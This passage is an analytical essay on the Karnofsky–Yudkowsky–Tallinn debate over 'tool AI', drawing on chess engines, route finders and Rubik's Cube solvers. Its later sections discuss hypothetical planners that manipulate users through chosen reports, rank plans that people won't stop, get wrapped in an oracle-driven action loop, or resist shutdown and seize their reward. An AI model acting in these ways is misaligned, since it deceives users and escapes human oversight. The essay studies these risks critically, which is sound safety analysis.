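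A chess engine has a fixed list of actions and a fixed model of the world, two of the limits that made Google Maps safe to consult. Its model is also better than a road map because the rules of chess are complete and do not change, whereas a road can close overnight.

The third limit was that a basic route finder has no model of its user. A chess engine does model its opponent, because it has to predict replies, but the model is crude. Minimax treats the opponent as someone who sees whatever the program sees, scores positions exactly as it does, and wants the opposite result. Human players often set traps by choosing an inferior move in the hope that the opponent will overlook the refutation. A pure minimax program won't choose a move it scores as inferior, because its search assumes the opponent will find the refutation.

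This is a better argument for Karnofsky's view of trickery than the one he gave. He wrote that programs like Rybka had no "driving utility function of any kind", but an engine does search for the highest score against an opponent. It doesn't try to deceive because it can't represent a person who believes something false. That protection would disappear if programmers gave it a realistic model of human error. Some engines already have a "contempt" setting, which makes them avoid draws against opponents assumed to be weaker. The setting affects only how they play chess, because they can still make only legal moves.

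The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess robot that resists being switched off so that it can keep winning. Such a robot would need a much larger set of states and actions than any of these engines had.

### A patch to protect one bishop

The comments under Yudkowsky's reply contain an argument about what happens when a programmer adds a crude rule to a chess engine. Yudkowsky had told someone to stop using the word "hardwiring" for rules put into an AI. He thought that people who used the word imagined an instruction with extra force, and that no line of code has more force than any other.

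Another commenter thought the word could make sense, and gave the example of a chess program with a patch that puts rescuing a threatened light-squared bishop ahead of everything except getting the king out of check. The patch would be short even if the program were very complex. The commenter didn't see why a patched program "would magically acquire a desire to behave as if it didn't have the patch".

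Yudkowsky replied by asking whether the opponent valued the bishop as much as the program did and, if not, whether the opponent knew the program valued it and set up attacks to exploit this. He also asked whether the programmers had to retrain the evaluation function, now that a good position was no longer simply one that led to checkmate. He said that adding the rule to Deep Blue was far from trivial because of alpha-beta search, which skips branches by predicting what the opponent would reject. The usual way of predicting this works only if both players value positions the same way.

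The earlier tree shows what goes wrong. Suppose the programmers add 4 points to any position in which the bishop survives, and the bishop survives only after the second reply to b. That position would ordinarily score 1, so the program now scores it as 5.

| Line | Opponent's score | Program's score with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| a, first reply | 3 | 3 |
| a, second reply | 5 | 5 |
| b, first reply | 2 | 2 |
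| b, second reply | 1 | 5 |

The opponent wants a low score and doesn't care about the bonus, so it would answer b with the second reply. The bishop survives, and the program gets 5 by its new standard. Move a would bring only 3. But alpha-beta abandons b when it reaches the 2, and plays a. Full minimax with the new scores makes the same mistake, because it assumes the opponent would avoid a position worth 5. A correct search must keep two scores for every position, and it can no longer use the simple rule for skipping branches.

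The commenter's cruder idea was to leave the evaluation function and opening book unchanged and add some logic that would take over only when the bishop was threatened. The aim was to make the program inconsistent and observe that it didn't resist.

This version avoids the trouble with alpha-beta, since the underlying search doesn't change. Yudkowsky answered that it would play badly. The patch moves the bishop to a square that is safe as long as the opponent isn't specifically trying to attack it. An opponent who notices the pattern attacks the bishop again and gains something each time. He thought Kasparov would crush a patched Deep Blue as soon as he realised what was happening.

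The search would also mispredict the program's own moves. If the opponent attacks a rook and the bishop together, the search predicts that the program will save the rook, which is worth more, but the patch then makes it save the bishop. Deep Blue's designers had wanted a machine with very few weaknesses, all of them hard to exploit, whereas an opponent who found this weakness could exploit it easily.

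This did not trouble the commenter, who had already said that such hacks might make an AI stupid in some ways and easy for humans to manipulate. The two concluded that they probably agreed.

The commenter was right that a chess engine doesn't resist a patch, because nothing in the program compares how it plays with the patch to how it would play without it. Yudkowsky was also right that a rule can be one sentence long in English and still fail to do what the sentence says. The patch might even put the bishop in more danger, since it gives opponents a reason to attack the bishop. His point also applies to a tool with no wish to deceive anybody, since an engine with this patch would recommend bad moves in analysis mode.

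The exchange is much less conclusive about general planners. Somebody asked whether the program left the patch alone only because nobody had given it general reasoning abilities. The commenter first said yes, then wasn't sure, and asked for a precise argument that every sufficiently powerful AI would try to become a consistent maximiser. One reply suggested that any powerful system must contain an optimiser, which would eventually override everything else, but this mostly states the conclusion without arguing for it.

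Another commenter gave a more helpful reply, arguing that a chess program able to work out how to win more often would have no reason to stop at removing the patch. It could also delete the enemy queen from its internal board, because its definition of winning refers only to that board. For a program to pursue winning in the real world, somebody would have to define what that meant, and the commenter couldn't see why a chess programmer would do so.

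### Asking Deep Blue "Why?"

Karnofsky wanted tools to show people their reasoning, but Yudkowsky used Deep Blue to argue that this could be much harder than it sounds. Suppose Deep Blue calculates that you must move a pawn or lose the game. If you ask why, the explanation is a search tree with billions of move sequences, ending in positions that the evaluation function has scored. He then imagined a planner that recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein will cure cancer. People couldn't even check for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted.

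A search that examines 200 million positions per second covers 36 billion in three minutes. Even with good pruning, the tree is too large for a person to read. To prove that a move is worth at least a certain score, the program has to consider every reply the opponent could make at every stage. In the ideal six-ply search, that requires examining 35 × 35 × 35 = 42,875 positions, and almost as many again to prove that no other move is better.

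Karnofsky answered in the comments that ordinary software had solved this kind of problem many times. He wrote that a dump of the calculations in Google Maps would mean nothing to him, but the route map helped him understand its predictions.

The chess equivalent of the route map is the principal variation, the line of play that the program calculates as best for both sides. In the small tree, it is move a followed by the first reply. A user who prefers b can play it on the screen, and the engine will show the reply that makes it worse. This works very well for blunders. When an engine finds that a move loses the queen, it will show how, and an average club player can check every step.

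The engine's line explains its choice less well when it only slightly prefers one quiet move to another. The line then ends in a position much like the alternatives, and the difference in score is the sum of many small terms. Programmers can print those terms if the evaluation function is hand-written, but a learned function has no such list, although researchers have since taught some of AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters.

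The best-known attempt to explain Deep Blue's moves concerns the second game of the 1997 match. The early moves were easy to explain. The first nine came from a human-prepared opening book, and the next eight came straight from the bonuses for moves that had worked well in grandmaster games. Bonuses of 17 and 9 hundredths of a pawn also favoured moves 18 and 19. After that, the search had no help from the book or the bonuses.

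Some of the later moves looked so human to Kasparov that he suspected a person had intervened. He asked for the machine's logs, which IBM refused to release at the time but later published. Few people were better qualified to recognise a good chess move, yet seeing the moves wasn't enough to convince him that the machine had chosen them. Still, IBM had built Deep Blue to beat Kasparov, not to explain its moves, so this is weak evidence about what a good interface could have done.

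Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed more deeply about what an interface needs in order to explain a plan. Karnofsky proposed that a tool should print its plans with "some fixed algorithm" that no utility function controls. Yudkowsky doubted that such an algorithm could explain the plans of an alien, superhuman planner without reasoning about which statements people would understand or misunderstand.

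Chess engines do have the kind of printer Karnofsky wanted. The principal variation comes directly out of the search, and the program doesn't select it because users will find it convincing. Players can read it because the engine represents the game in terms they already use, such as a knight on f3. Karnofsky's reply is right about Rybka, but Yudkowsky was worried about programs whose internal model of the world might not contain anything a person would recognise. The example of chess engines can't establish whether a fixed printer would work for those programs.

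### Teams of people and engines

Karnofsky told Tallinn in their first conversation that he expected human-computer teams to surpass human ability in any given domain before computers did so alone. He thought such teams might overtake the Singularity Institute's work, for example by gaining control of some very powerful technology first. Tallinn also called such teams the most powerful optimisers of the day, but concluded that developers would use early versions of an AGI to help build the later ones.

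In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match where both players could consult a computer. A month earlier, he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. Access to computers had apparently removed much of Kasparov's advantage, which came partly from calculating better than other people.

Freestyle tournaments allowed any combination of people and machines. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won a famous one against a field that included grandmasters with their own engines. The amateurs were good at deciding which positions to investigate and which program's analysis to trust. At that point, a person who understood engines could still add a lot to their play.

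Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces how people became less useful in teams that paired a human with a chess engine. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later, players who were often not grandmasters still won games by leaving most of the play to the engine and choosing between its suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because the human made a mistake, in some cases a slip of the mouse, that the other side's engine could exploit. People now mainly help by preparing openings before the game.

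Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, is the main form of competition where teams of humans and engines still compete. The international federation allows engines, and the great majority of top-level games now end in draws. The human players may be adding almost nothing to engines that are all about equally good, or their contribution may no longer show in the results because chess is probably a draw when neither side makes a serious mistake.

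Karnofsky predicted an order of events, and chess doesn't contradict it. A strong player using a weaker program to catch blunders could probably have beaten any unaided human some years before Deep Blue did, though nobody arranged such a match. But his argument also depends on human-machine teams leading for long enough to do something important. By Gwern's dates, their lead in chess ended about ten years after Deep Blue's victory, so chess was already a doubtful example when Tallinn praised such teams in 2011.

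The history fits Yudkowsky's account better. He had described chess programs designed to take human advice as a real but exceptional field of study that existed mainly where computers couldn't yet do something that people could.

The mouse slips are surprising if the human is meant to be the safeguard, because they happened at the step Karnofsky wanted to keep in human hands, where a person carries out the recommendation. A driver can catch a mistake in the map by checking the route against the road, but a chess player sees nothing on the board that the engine hasn't already been given. Once the engine's judgement is better than the player's, a second look mostly adds a chance of error.

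## The reply that a general planner differs in kind

A route finder and a chess engine are safe to consult largely because their programmers gave them a fixed list of moves and a simple model of the world. A planner that could handle any goal would have to work without either limit. Tallinn and Yudkowsky thought this made it a different kind of program, so they were not much reassured by the good record of Google Maps and Rybka. Karnofsky disagreed, and on 18 May 2011 he wrote to Tallinn describing how he pictured the code.

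### The sketch of the Google Maps AGI

With simpler names, the program in Karnofsky and Tallinn goes like this:

```
score = build_scorer(user_request)
for each action in all_possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    if score(outcome) is the highest so far:
        best = action
report(best)
```

The first line turns the user's request into a utility function. Karnofsky wanted this step to interpret what a speaker means about as well as a person does. The loop takes every possible action, predicts its outcome from a fixed set of data too large for any human to process, and keeps the action with the highest score. The last line opens an interface like Google Maps's that breaks the chosen action into parts and shows what would probably happen at different times and under different assumptions.

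Karnofsky thought only the prediction function had to exceed what people and computers could do at the time. He expected programmers to work out how humans turn data into predictions, then run the same method on better hardware. He compared this to arithmetic, where computers overtook people almost overnight without rewriting their own code. When he asked Tallinn which part of the sketch worried him, Tallinn also picked the prediction function.

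In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky identified four parts of a general planner that nobody knew how to build: those that would understand what the user wants, model the world, find a good plan without trying every possible one, and give the user an explanation. He called these parts "magical", meaning only that nobody had yet said how they worked.

In Google Maps, people have already done most of this work. The user picks a destination from a map, so the program hardly has to interpret the request. Engineers built the road graph and chose the search algorithm, and a designer chose to explain the answer with a coloured line. One commenter pointed out that choosing how to explain an answer becomes much harder when the answer could be about anything. The programmer would have to write software that can work out on its own that a map is a good way to explain a route, and find an equally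 good way to explain a drug or a tax reform.

Yudkowsky gave an example of how a program's explanation of its plan can go wrong. The program recommends freeing up a huge amount of computer storage by overwriting everybody's music collection. If it has no information that people value music, it may not mention this effect. The designers could tell it to report all changes to files, but then it might also list changes to its own internal files. Every action has far too many consequences to list, so the report must leave out nearly all of them. To make a good choice of what to include, the program needs much the same knowledge of human values as it needs for the scoring.

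A later commenter tried to fill in the missing parts with a design in which a language system turns the request into a goal and asks questions when it is unsure. A simulator generates perhaps millions of plans that reach the goal, and a model of the user ranks them by how much the user would like them. The commenter had almost written "how likely the human is to approve them", but realised that ranking plans by approval would reward deception. A display lets people explore the top-ranked plans and warns them about the consequences most likely to upset them.

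The commenter thought this would work if engineers first solved four problems. They would need to search through plans without creating a second optimiser with its own aims inside the search, and to keep the program suitably unsure about what people value. They would also need a very good model of people, with some way to tell how good it was, and a way to stop the planner from exploiting that model's blind spots. The commenter described these four components more precisely but still left them unexplained.

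### Nobody can try every action

The loop over all possible actions could never finish. If a plan is 100 words long and the program has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 possible strings of words, most of them gibberish. A computer that had checked a billion billion strings every second since the universe began would have checked fewer than 10^36.

Karnofsky may have meant the loop only as shorthand, and Google Maps doesn't try every route either. Yudkowsky was more interested in what happens once a program has to search selectively. The program's answer then depends on the scoring rule and on which plans the search generates most readily. The user's request affects only the scoring rule.

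For example, a town council might ask a planning program how to stop the river flooding the high street. The council could raise the embankment, demolish the lowest houses, or divert the water into the next valley. If the scoring rule considers only flooding and cost, these plans might score about the same. The program will then report whichever one its search reaches first, so a different search algorithm could produce very different advice.

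This isn't unique to general planners, because the search affects the answer in narrow programs too. Weighted A* returned the slower route through B simply because it looked there first. But the programmer knew in advance how much slower the route could be, and the only cost was a longer drive. Nobody can give a similar guarantee for the flood plans. There is no known heuristic for the distance to a dry high street, and a plan can be terrible in ways the scoring rule doesn't measure. (Yudkowsky's own example was the Rubik's Cube, where people can count the moves in any solution but have no perfect measure of how far away the solved cube is.)

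Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) adds a real case. Researchers used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the best designs so far, to produce a circuit that would oscillate. One successful design turned out to be a crude radio receiver. It met the researchers' criterion in an unintended way, by amplifying signals it picked up from nearby computers.

The search could find this solution because the researchers tested each design on real hardware in a real room. The same circuit would have failed in a simulator that left out radio waves. This partly supports Karnofsky, who wanted his program to calculate from fixed data and leave experiments to people. But a planner that can advise on anything would need to model radio waves, along with hospitals and voters, and could then find equally strange solutions by calculation alone.

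### When the report is chosen for its effect

Yudkowsky expected users to get tired of taking answers on trust and ask for plans they could understand. The designers would add this requirement to the utility function, and the program would then choose what to tell people based on how its answers would affect them.

He borrowed an example from the commenter Viliam_Bur. A patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that there isn't one and that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which fulfills the prediction and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

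Whether a program would do this depends on what it scores. Suppose it gives 100 points for getting rid of the disease and subtracts one point for every £10 spent, and a course of tablets costs £200.

| Text on the screen | What the patient does | Score of the plan, if followed | Score of showing the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the tablets | Takes them | 80 | 80 |
| End your life | Ignores the advice | 100 | 0 |
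| You will die soon whatever you do | Commits suicide | Not a plan | 100 |

Karnofsky's sketch scores plans, so with this rule it would openly recommend suicide, and most patients would see at once that something was wrong with the program. A program that used the same bad rule to score the effect of its own text would choose the prophecy instead, and the patient would get no such warning.

Karnofsky's answer, that the report step should not maximise anything, deals with this example. It is less clear whether anyone could build such a step for a planner with a very complicated model of the world. Armstrong argued in *Tools versus agents* that the ability to summarise is nearly the whole problem. An efficient plan for ending human suffering might kill all humans, but its written steps would only be to fund a certain laboratory, email a certain politician or type in a long series of commands.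 People would have to trust the summary to learn what the plan would do.

The summary therefore needs its own standard of quality. If the standard is that people will later agree the summary was good, a plan that rewires their minds to agree will score very well. The designers can't ask people to choose the best of several summaries either, because those people don't know what the plans really involve. Armstrong thought that spot checks would make a tool somewhat safer than a free agent, but he considered them a weak security measure.

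He also argued that the reader's reaction can influence the choice of plan even if nobody designs the report to persuade. Suppose a plan begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. An agent could start working through the list. People following a tool's instructions would stop after a death or two, so the plan would fail, and the tool would rank it low. The plans at the top would be ones that nobody wanted to stop until it was too late. Many would also bring people back to the program for more advice, because a superintelligent adviser is useful for almost any goal. (One commenter took a more cheerful view. People would refuse to kill everybody, so a tool that predicted their refusal wouldn't suggest it.)

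Armstrong assumes that the program predicts whether people will carry out the plan, but Karnofsky's sketch doesn't specify this. If the prediction function treats every plan as carried out, the plan to kill Abdul keeps its high score and appears on the screen, where people can see it.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made a similar suggestion, that the designers replace the real user in the program's model of the world with one who always follows its recommendations. The program would then have nothing to gain by tricking anyone. Yudkowsky called this "in a certain sense ingenious" but said he would never implement it literally. He asked how the program would report its plans and the reasons for them, and whether anybody would check the altered model against the true one.

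The altered model can make a bad plan look good. A treatment that works only if the patient never misses a dose will look excellent in a model with a perfectly obedient patient, but it may be wrong for a real one. Another commenter wanted to forbid self-fulfilling prophecies, and somebody replied that a good plan is one. It predicts a good result, which happens because somebody reads the plan and acts on it.

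A program that finds routes can usually leave the user out of its model, because the fastest road is much the same for everyone. But good advice about medicine or politics requires predicting what people will do, including the person who asked. This makes the risk of manipulation a much better reason to treat general planners as a different kind of program than the impossibility of trying every action.

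### Planners that do research

One commenter summarized Yudkowsky's post, and Yudkowsky endorsed the summary. Another commenter added a point that seemed to be missing. A system that does long research, has new ideas and writes programs for its own internal experiments seems much more effective and much riskier than a chess program, which runs a simple, fixed search over a fixed and narrow representation of the world.

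On this view, something could go wrong during the calculation, before anyone reads a report. A chess engine's programmers know what its calculation consists of, but if a planner writes its own programs, part of its calculation is code that no person has seen.

Tallinn had asked about this in 2011. He wanted to know what would guarantee that an oracle caused no harmful side effects while working on a really hard question, such as whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science. The oracle would have powerful parts working on the answer and might know the laws of physics better than people do. Karnofsky answered only that this sounded like a reasonable test for someone worried that their oracle was unsafe.

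Tallinn returned to the subject on 22 June. Now that they were discussing a program that could do every intellectual task, he thought the prediction function had become "a rug" with all the potential problems swept under it. Karnofsky disagreed in a reply the same day. He said that to compare several actions, a computer must be able to estimate the results of each without performing it, as people do in their heads. He described prediction as a mathematical formula applied to data, and he couldn't see how it would interfere with the world.

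Bostrom's book describes one way the calculation could become dangerous. A sophisticated program might plan its own search, deciding where to look first, what data to gather and how to use its computing power. It might then discover that more hardware would help, or that people were likely to interrupt it. This is a more detailed version of Tallinn's fear that a program might turn the planet into computing hardware. But to get more hardware, the program would also need some way to act on the world during the search, and Karnofsky's sketch doesn't give it one.

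A commenter also passed on an argument from Bostrom that an agent might be safer than a tool, because if something went wrong, an agent with safe goals would still pursue them, whereas a tool's behaviour would be unpredictable. Somebody objected that a tool only computes a function, and that its output does nothing until a person uses it. Bostrom's argument also depends on somebody having already given the agent safe goals, which was the problem the Singularity Institute was trying to solve.

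The ability to do research is separate from knowledge of the world. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagined a program that only proves mathematical statements. It has the axioms, the statement and its own source code. It can write and run any program inside a virtual computer, and it returns to its original state after every problem. This program does research and might even improve itself, but it has no information about people or the Earth. The commenter thought it would be safe.

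Another commenter replied that such a program could discover only results in abstract mathematics. Knowledge of real physics would make it more useful, and enough detailed knowledge about the Earth and humans could make it very dangerous. If that is right, the narrow representation protects us more than the simple search does. A chess program has both, so we can't learn from chess alone which one matters.

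Karnofsky's fixed data was supposed to provide some protection here, but a useful adviser would probably have to keep learning. One commenter gave the example of a general who asks every day where to put the air defences. The general will want the program to remember what the enemy did yesterday. Stored information can change a program's behaviour as much as new code can, so the program could start to behave very differently without anyone editing its code.

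### Extending a route finder step by step

Yudkowsky also denied that a general planner would grow out of ordinary software. He wrote that anyone who tried to turn a route program into an AI by adding more kinds of planning was "doomed", and that experienced people knew this. An ordinary programmer works out how to solve a problem and writes the solution as code, but Yudkowsky thought an AI programmer has to solve problems about thinking itself so that the program can solve the rest.

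His point, if correct, weakens Karnofsky's argument that a tool should be the default expectation. If AGI doesn't descend from programs like Google Maps, its developers may not inherit the habits that made those programs easy to use safely. But his point doesn't show that a general planner would be dangerous or couldn't be a tool. Karnofsky found it plausible that AGI would need a substantially different approach, but he didn't see why the difference would favour proving a program safe in advance over running it as a tool and checking what it recommends.

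One commenter imagined a more gradual way to get there. Thousands of teams would write thousands of narrow tools, with people working in between. One tool would decide which others to call, and another would choose the answers to show. The commenter thought this was much less dangerous than a single piece of code that could solve any problem, but admitted that a program able to write all those tools itself would need general intelligence. In 2012 nobody could test which path would work. (Today's most general programs grew out of language models, which are neither an extended route finder nor a finished theory of thinking.)

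### Tallinn's dilemma and the master program

On 26 May 2011, Tallinn argued that the Google Maps AGI was either narrow, and safe only because it was weak, or an oracle in disguise. He guessed from Karnofsky's answers so far that it was narrow. Karnofsky had written that such a program could easily be clever enough to create all-powerful weapons and cure every disease, yet be unable to improve its own prediction method. He argued that evolution had developed the human method through millions of years of trial and error in the real world, an opportunity the program wouldn't have. Tallinn replied that human thinking was a recent product of evolution, which had used unsuitable materials and selected for the survival of genes. He expected a non-human mind to find plenty of easy improvements.

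Karnofsky didn't accept that his program had to be narrow. He argued that even if it could usefully rewrite itself, its owner might be afraid to let it and could use it for something else. Tallinn then suggested assuming that the program was better than the best human teams at every intellectual task, including programming. Karnofsky still thought it would be safe in itself, because it could suggest building another AGI but couldn't build one.

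In effect, Karnofsky had accepted that the program was a general oracle and denied that this made it unsafe. That is a coherent answer to the dilemma, but it makes safety depend entirely on the gap between a suggestion and an action. Tallinn's "master program" shows how small that gap can be. His example was a program with the goal of removing oxygen from the atmosphere, which would look roughly like this:

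```
repeat:
    packet = ask_oracle("What data should I send to the internet
                         to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere?")
    send(packet)
```

The loop needs no intelligence because the oracle does all the planning. Anyone with access to the oracle could write the loop, and Tallinn thought a bug might even create the connection by accident. This follows from Karnofsky's own claim about separability, since programmers who can easily remove the step that carries out an action can easily put it back. The IBM employee who moved Deep Blue's pieces did this step by hand.

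Karnofsky noted that a program that could only send data might achieve less than an able-bodied person with plenty of money, and he was more worried about that person. He agreed that the Google Maps AGI would be "an enormously dangerous entity", because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. A week's head start might be enough for a greedy owner to build an advantage that nobody could overcome. He thought it would be safe if the owner had good intentions and let other people impose checks.

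Both men thought the program was dangerous, as Tallinn noted on 17 May, but they disagreed about whether the institute's research would help. Karnofsky pointed out that a malicious owner wouldn't use research on Friendliness. Tallinn thought the research would make it more likely that careful people built the program, and that those people would benefit from safety tools.

Tallinn also asked whether competing groups would try to reduce the time their programs spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed that they would, but didn't think it mattered much, because the first reckless owner would probably win anyway. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post later worked out how strong the pressure could be. If the human takes up 10% of the time in each round of work, even an infinitely fast machine would make the whole process only ten times as fast, unless the owner removes the human.

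This is a problem for Karnofsky's view that misuse is the main danger. The better the tool gets, the more its owner loses by waiting for a person to approve each step. An owner with good intentions could write the master program just to save time.

### "Reference class tennis"

Karnofsky tried to make his case without relying on Google Maps. In the comments on *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, he used AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced the data it has received, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it in full, but its equations are exact.

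Karnofsky proposed that a program based on an efficient approximation should calculate the best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about it, but contain no code for carrying it out. People would examine the policy, adjust the utility function if the policy looked destructive, and run the program again. Once satisfied, they would implement the policy by other means, and they could automate more of the process after it had worked reliably. He thought such experiments would be better than trying to develop a theory of Friendliness before anyone had a working AGI.

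Yudkowsky answered that AIXI's equations couldn't express the goals Karnofsky had in mind. AIXI can maximise only some feature of the data it receives, such as a reward signal. It may model the world in terms of atoms, quantum fields or something no human has thought of, and nothing specifies which part of that model represents a cancer patient. Its plans are strings of output signals, which a person couldn't read if they were printed.

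A commenter thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating the second difficulty. People could inspect the short programs that AIXI uses as models, or look at samples of the future data it expects. If they had fed it the whole of Wikipedia, it could show them likely future versions of Wikipedia, which would reveal a lot about the effects of a plan. This seems a fair reply about prediction. It doesn't solve the problem of telling AIXI to cure cancer rather than to make its data look as if somebody had. (Yudkowsky's post also claimed that Hutter had realised, after talking to people at the institute, that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button. A commenter reported that Hutter denied ever saying so.)

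Karnofsky said he wasn't recommending AIXI and had used it only to be precise. When he then went back to the example of Google Maps and its readable route map, Yudkowsky complained about "reference class tennis".

His examples of other players were the economist Robin Hanson, who compared AI to the farming and industrial revolutions, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who compared it to technologies that improve at a steady exponential rate. Yudkowsky traced this style of argument to Socrates, who reasoned that the living must come from the dead because opposites come from each other, as waking comes from sleep. He preferred his conversations with Bostrom, who was more favourable to oracles than he was, in which they would take a particular design and try to work out what it would do.

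When other commenters pressed him, Yudkowsky added that another sign of the game is that the new thing differs from all the old examples more than they differ from each other. He said he would argue strongly that AGI differs in this way from programs like Google Maps, though he accepted that people could dispute it. He saw only small and forgivable traces of Karnofsky using the comparison to shut down further argument.

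Several commenters thought this was unfair. One said that Yudkowsky had found a way to win the argument while pretending to stay out of it, by declaring that evidence about similar things didn't count. Another accused him of favouring a comparison of his own, with conscious beings. He had also made a comparison when he answered Karnofsky's list of advisory programs with a list of programs that act without asking.

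Karnofsky had asked for real software on which his approach had failed, and a commenter suggested cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation code. Engineers check such programs thoroughly before relying on them. But people elsewhere in the comments pointed out that NASA also tested its code in simulations, and that a cipher can fail even after a hundred researchers have checked the proof. The proof may assume an ideal machine, while a real one leaks secrets through its timing or heat. These cases support doing both kinds of checking.

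Yudkowsky was right that a long list of harmless programs proves very little. But comparing a new program with an old one can still be useful if it identifies what made the old one safe, because people can then ask whether the new one would share that feature. Google Maps is safe to consult because of its fixed map, its fixed list of moves and its lack of information about the user. Karnofsky usually emphasized that it only reports results, which could also be true of a general planner. Yudkowsky usually emphasized that it is simple compared with a brain, which doesn't by itself explain why a more complex planner would be harmful.

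Karnofsky later summed up the debate in a comment. He wrote that he and Yudkowsky had different intuitions about whether tools were feasible, safe and useful, and that he saw no clear way to resolve the disagreement because so many details of the technology were unknown. He still rejected the claim that the idea of a tool was incoherent or that "tool" was just another name for an oracle, though he admitted he had had limited success in stating the distinction formally. Another commenter replied that Karnofsky was the first person to suggest there was a difference.

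He also answered the objection that agents would beat tools because they don't have to wait for people. He thought that building tools was probably the faster way to develop a capable AGI, and that if it wasn't, the institute's work on Friendliness would probably be of little value anyway. That was consistent with his original objection that even a Friendly utility function checked by the world's best experts would probably end in disaster.

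## The Rubik's Cube: a claim about planning that can be checked

Most of the argument about general planners concerned programs that nobody could build, but Yudkowsky also made a claim about the Rubik's Cube, which any computer can simulate perfectly. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, he used the puzzle to argue that a planner good enough to beat humanity would also have to do research.

The argument, a reply to Karnofsky's plan to run the human method of prediction on faster hardware, goes roughly like this:

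1. A program can calculate exactly what any turn does to the cube, and can count the moves in any solution it looks at.
2. Nobody has a perfect way of measuring how far a scrambled cube is from the solved one, so exact knowledge of the moves doesn't reveal the shortest solution.
3. The human brain's own way of planning can't produce a 20-move solution. People got there only through about 30 years of mathematics and programming, by writing software that works differently from their own thinking.
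4. A planner that is going to find better solutions than people have found must therefore be able to do "original computer science research" and write its own code.

If the last step is right, the worry about planners that write their own code applies to every planner good enough to beat people.

### Twenty moves are always enough

The cube has 8 corner pieces, each with three possible orientations, and 12 edge pieces, each with two. Turning the faces can produce only one in 12 of the conceivable arrangements. The number of reachable positions is therefore 8! × 3^8 × 12! × 2^12 ÷ 12 = 43,252,003,274,489,856,000, or about 43 quintillion.

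Methods that a person can memorise usually need more than 40 moves to solve the cube, counting any turn of one face, including a half turn, as one move. In 1981 Morwen Thistlethwaite proved that 52 moves were always enough, and others gradually lowered the figure. In 1995 Michael Reid proved that one position, with every piece in its place but all the edges flipped, needs 20. In 2010 Rokicki, Kociemba and colleagues proved in *God's Number is 20* that no position needs more.

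They split the positions into about 2.2 billion sets, each small enough to fit in a PC's memory. Turning a scrambled cube upside down or reflecting it in a mirror doesn't make it any harder to solve, so one solution can cover up to 48 positions. Shortcuts like this left only about 56 million sets to solve. Google donated the computer time, and the job took a few weeks, compared with about 35 years on a good desktop computer.

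One position was already known to need 20 moves, so the researchers accepted any solution of 20 moves or fewer instead of finding the shortest solution to every position. This made the work about 500 times faster.

### Korf's solver

Yudkowsky wrote that "we still can't compute the actual, minimum solution to all Cubes". That is fair if it means working through every position, which would have taken the same desktop more than 17,000 years. But computers had been able to find the shortest solution to a given scrambled cube since Korf (1997) solved ten random cubes in *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases*.

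Korf's heuristic came from three stored tables. The first covered only the corners, which have 88,179,840 arrangements, few enough for a program to work outwards from the solved cube and record how many moves each one takes. Solving the whole cube includes solving the corners, so the number in the table can never be higher than the number of moves the whole cube needs. The other two tables covered six edges each, and Korf used the highest of the three numbers. All three tables fitted into 82 megabytes and took about an hour to compute.

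A* keeps a list of positions, which for the cube would have filled the computer's memory, so Korf used a variant called iterative-deepening A*. It looks for a solution within a fixed number of moves and raises the limit by one each time it fails. If the limit is 18, the program has made 10 moves, and the tables show that at least 9 more are needed, it abandons that line and tries another. The first solution it finds must be the shortest, because it has already ruled out any solution with fewer moves.

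One of the ten cubes needed 16 moves, three needed 17 and six needed 18. The program generated just over a trillion positions to solve the hardest one, which would take about 17 days at its speed of 700,000 positions a second. Korf estimated that searching with a simpler heuristic, based on how far each edge piece was from its proper place, would have taken over 250 years for an 18-move cube. By the time of the 20-move proof, a good desktop could solve a random position optimally in about three seconds.

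So Yudkowsky was right that no measure of distance is both quick and perfect, but he drew the wrong conclusion from this. A computer with enough time to search can find the shortest solution using an imperfect measure, as long as that measure never overestimates the distance.

Korf's result also makes the ordinary cube an awkward test. Nobody can improve on the shortest solution, so a planner can do better than humanity only by being faster or needing less help.

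### How DeepCubeA learned to estimate distance

Korf could design his tables because he understood the puzzle. In 1985 he had also written a program that learned to solve the cube, but its solutions averaged 86 moves. DeepCubeA, presented in *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search* (Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues, 2019), replaced the tables with a neural network and did much better.

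The cube has no opponent, so self-play is no use, and a program that turns the faces at random will practically never reach the solved position. DeepCubeA therefore learned backwards. It started with a solved cube and scrambled it with between 1 and 30 random quarter turns. It then tried each of the 12 quarter turns possible from there, used the network to estimate the distance that would remain, took the lowest estimate and added one:

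new estimate = 1 + lowest estimate among the 12 neighbouring positions

The program then adjusted the network to bring its output closer to this new estimate. Only the solved cube had a fixed value, 0.

A network can learn from its own estimates. Suppose one starts by estimating 0 turns to the solution for every position and learns each new estimate perfectly. After one round, it estimates 1 for every scrambled cube, which is correct only for cubes one turn from the solution. After two rounds, it still estimates 1 for those cubes and estimates 2 for all other scrambled cubes, so its estimates for cubes two turns away are also correct. Each round extends the correct estimates by one turn. A real network learns less neatly, but DeepCubeA also became good at nearly solved cubes first. Training took 36 hours and 10 billion examples.

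DeepCubeA solved a cube by running weighted A* with the network's estimate as the heuristic. It took 10,000 positions off the list at a time so graphics processors could evaluate them in parallel.

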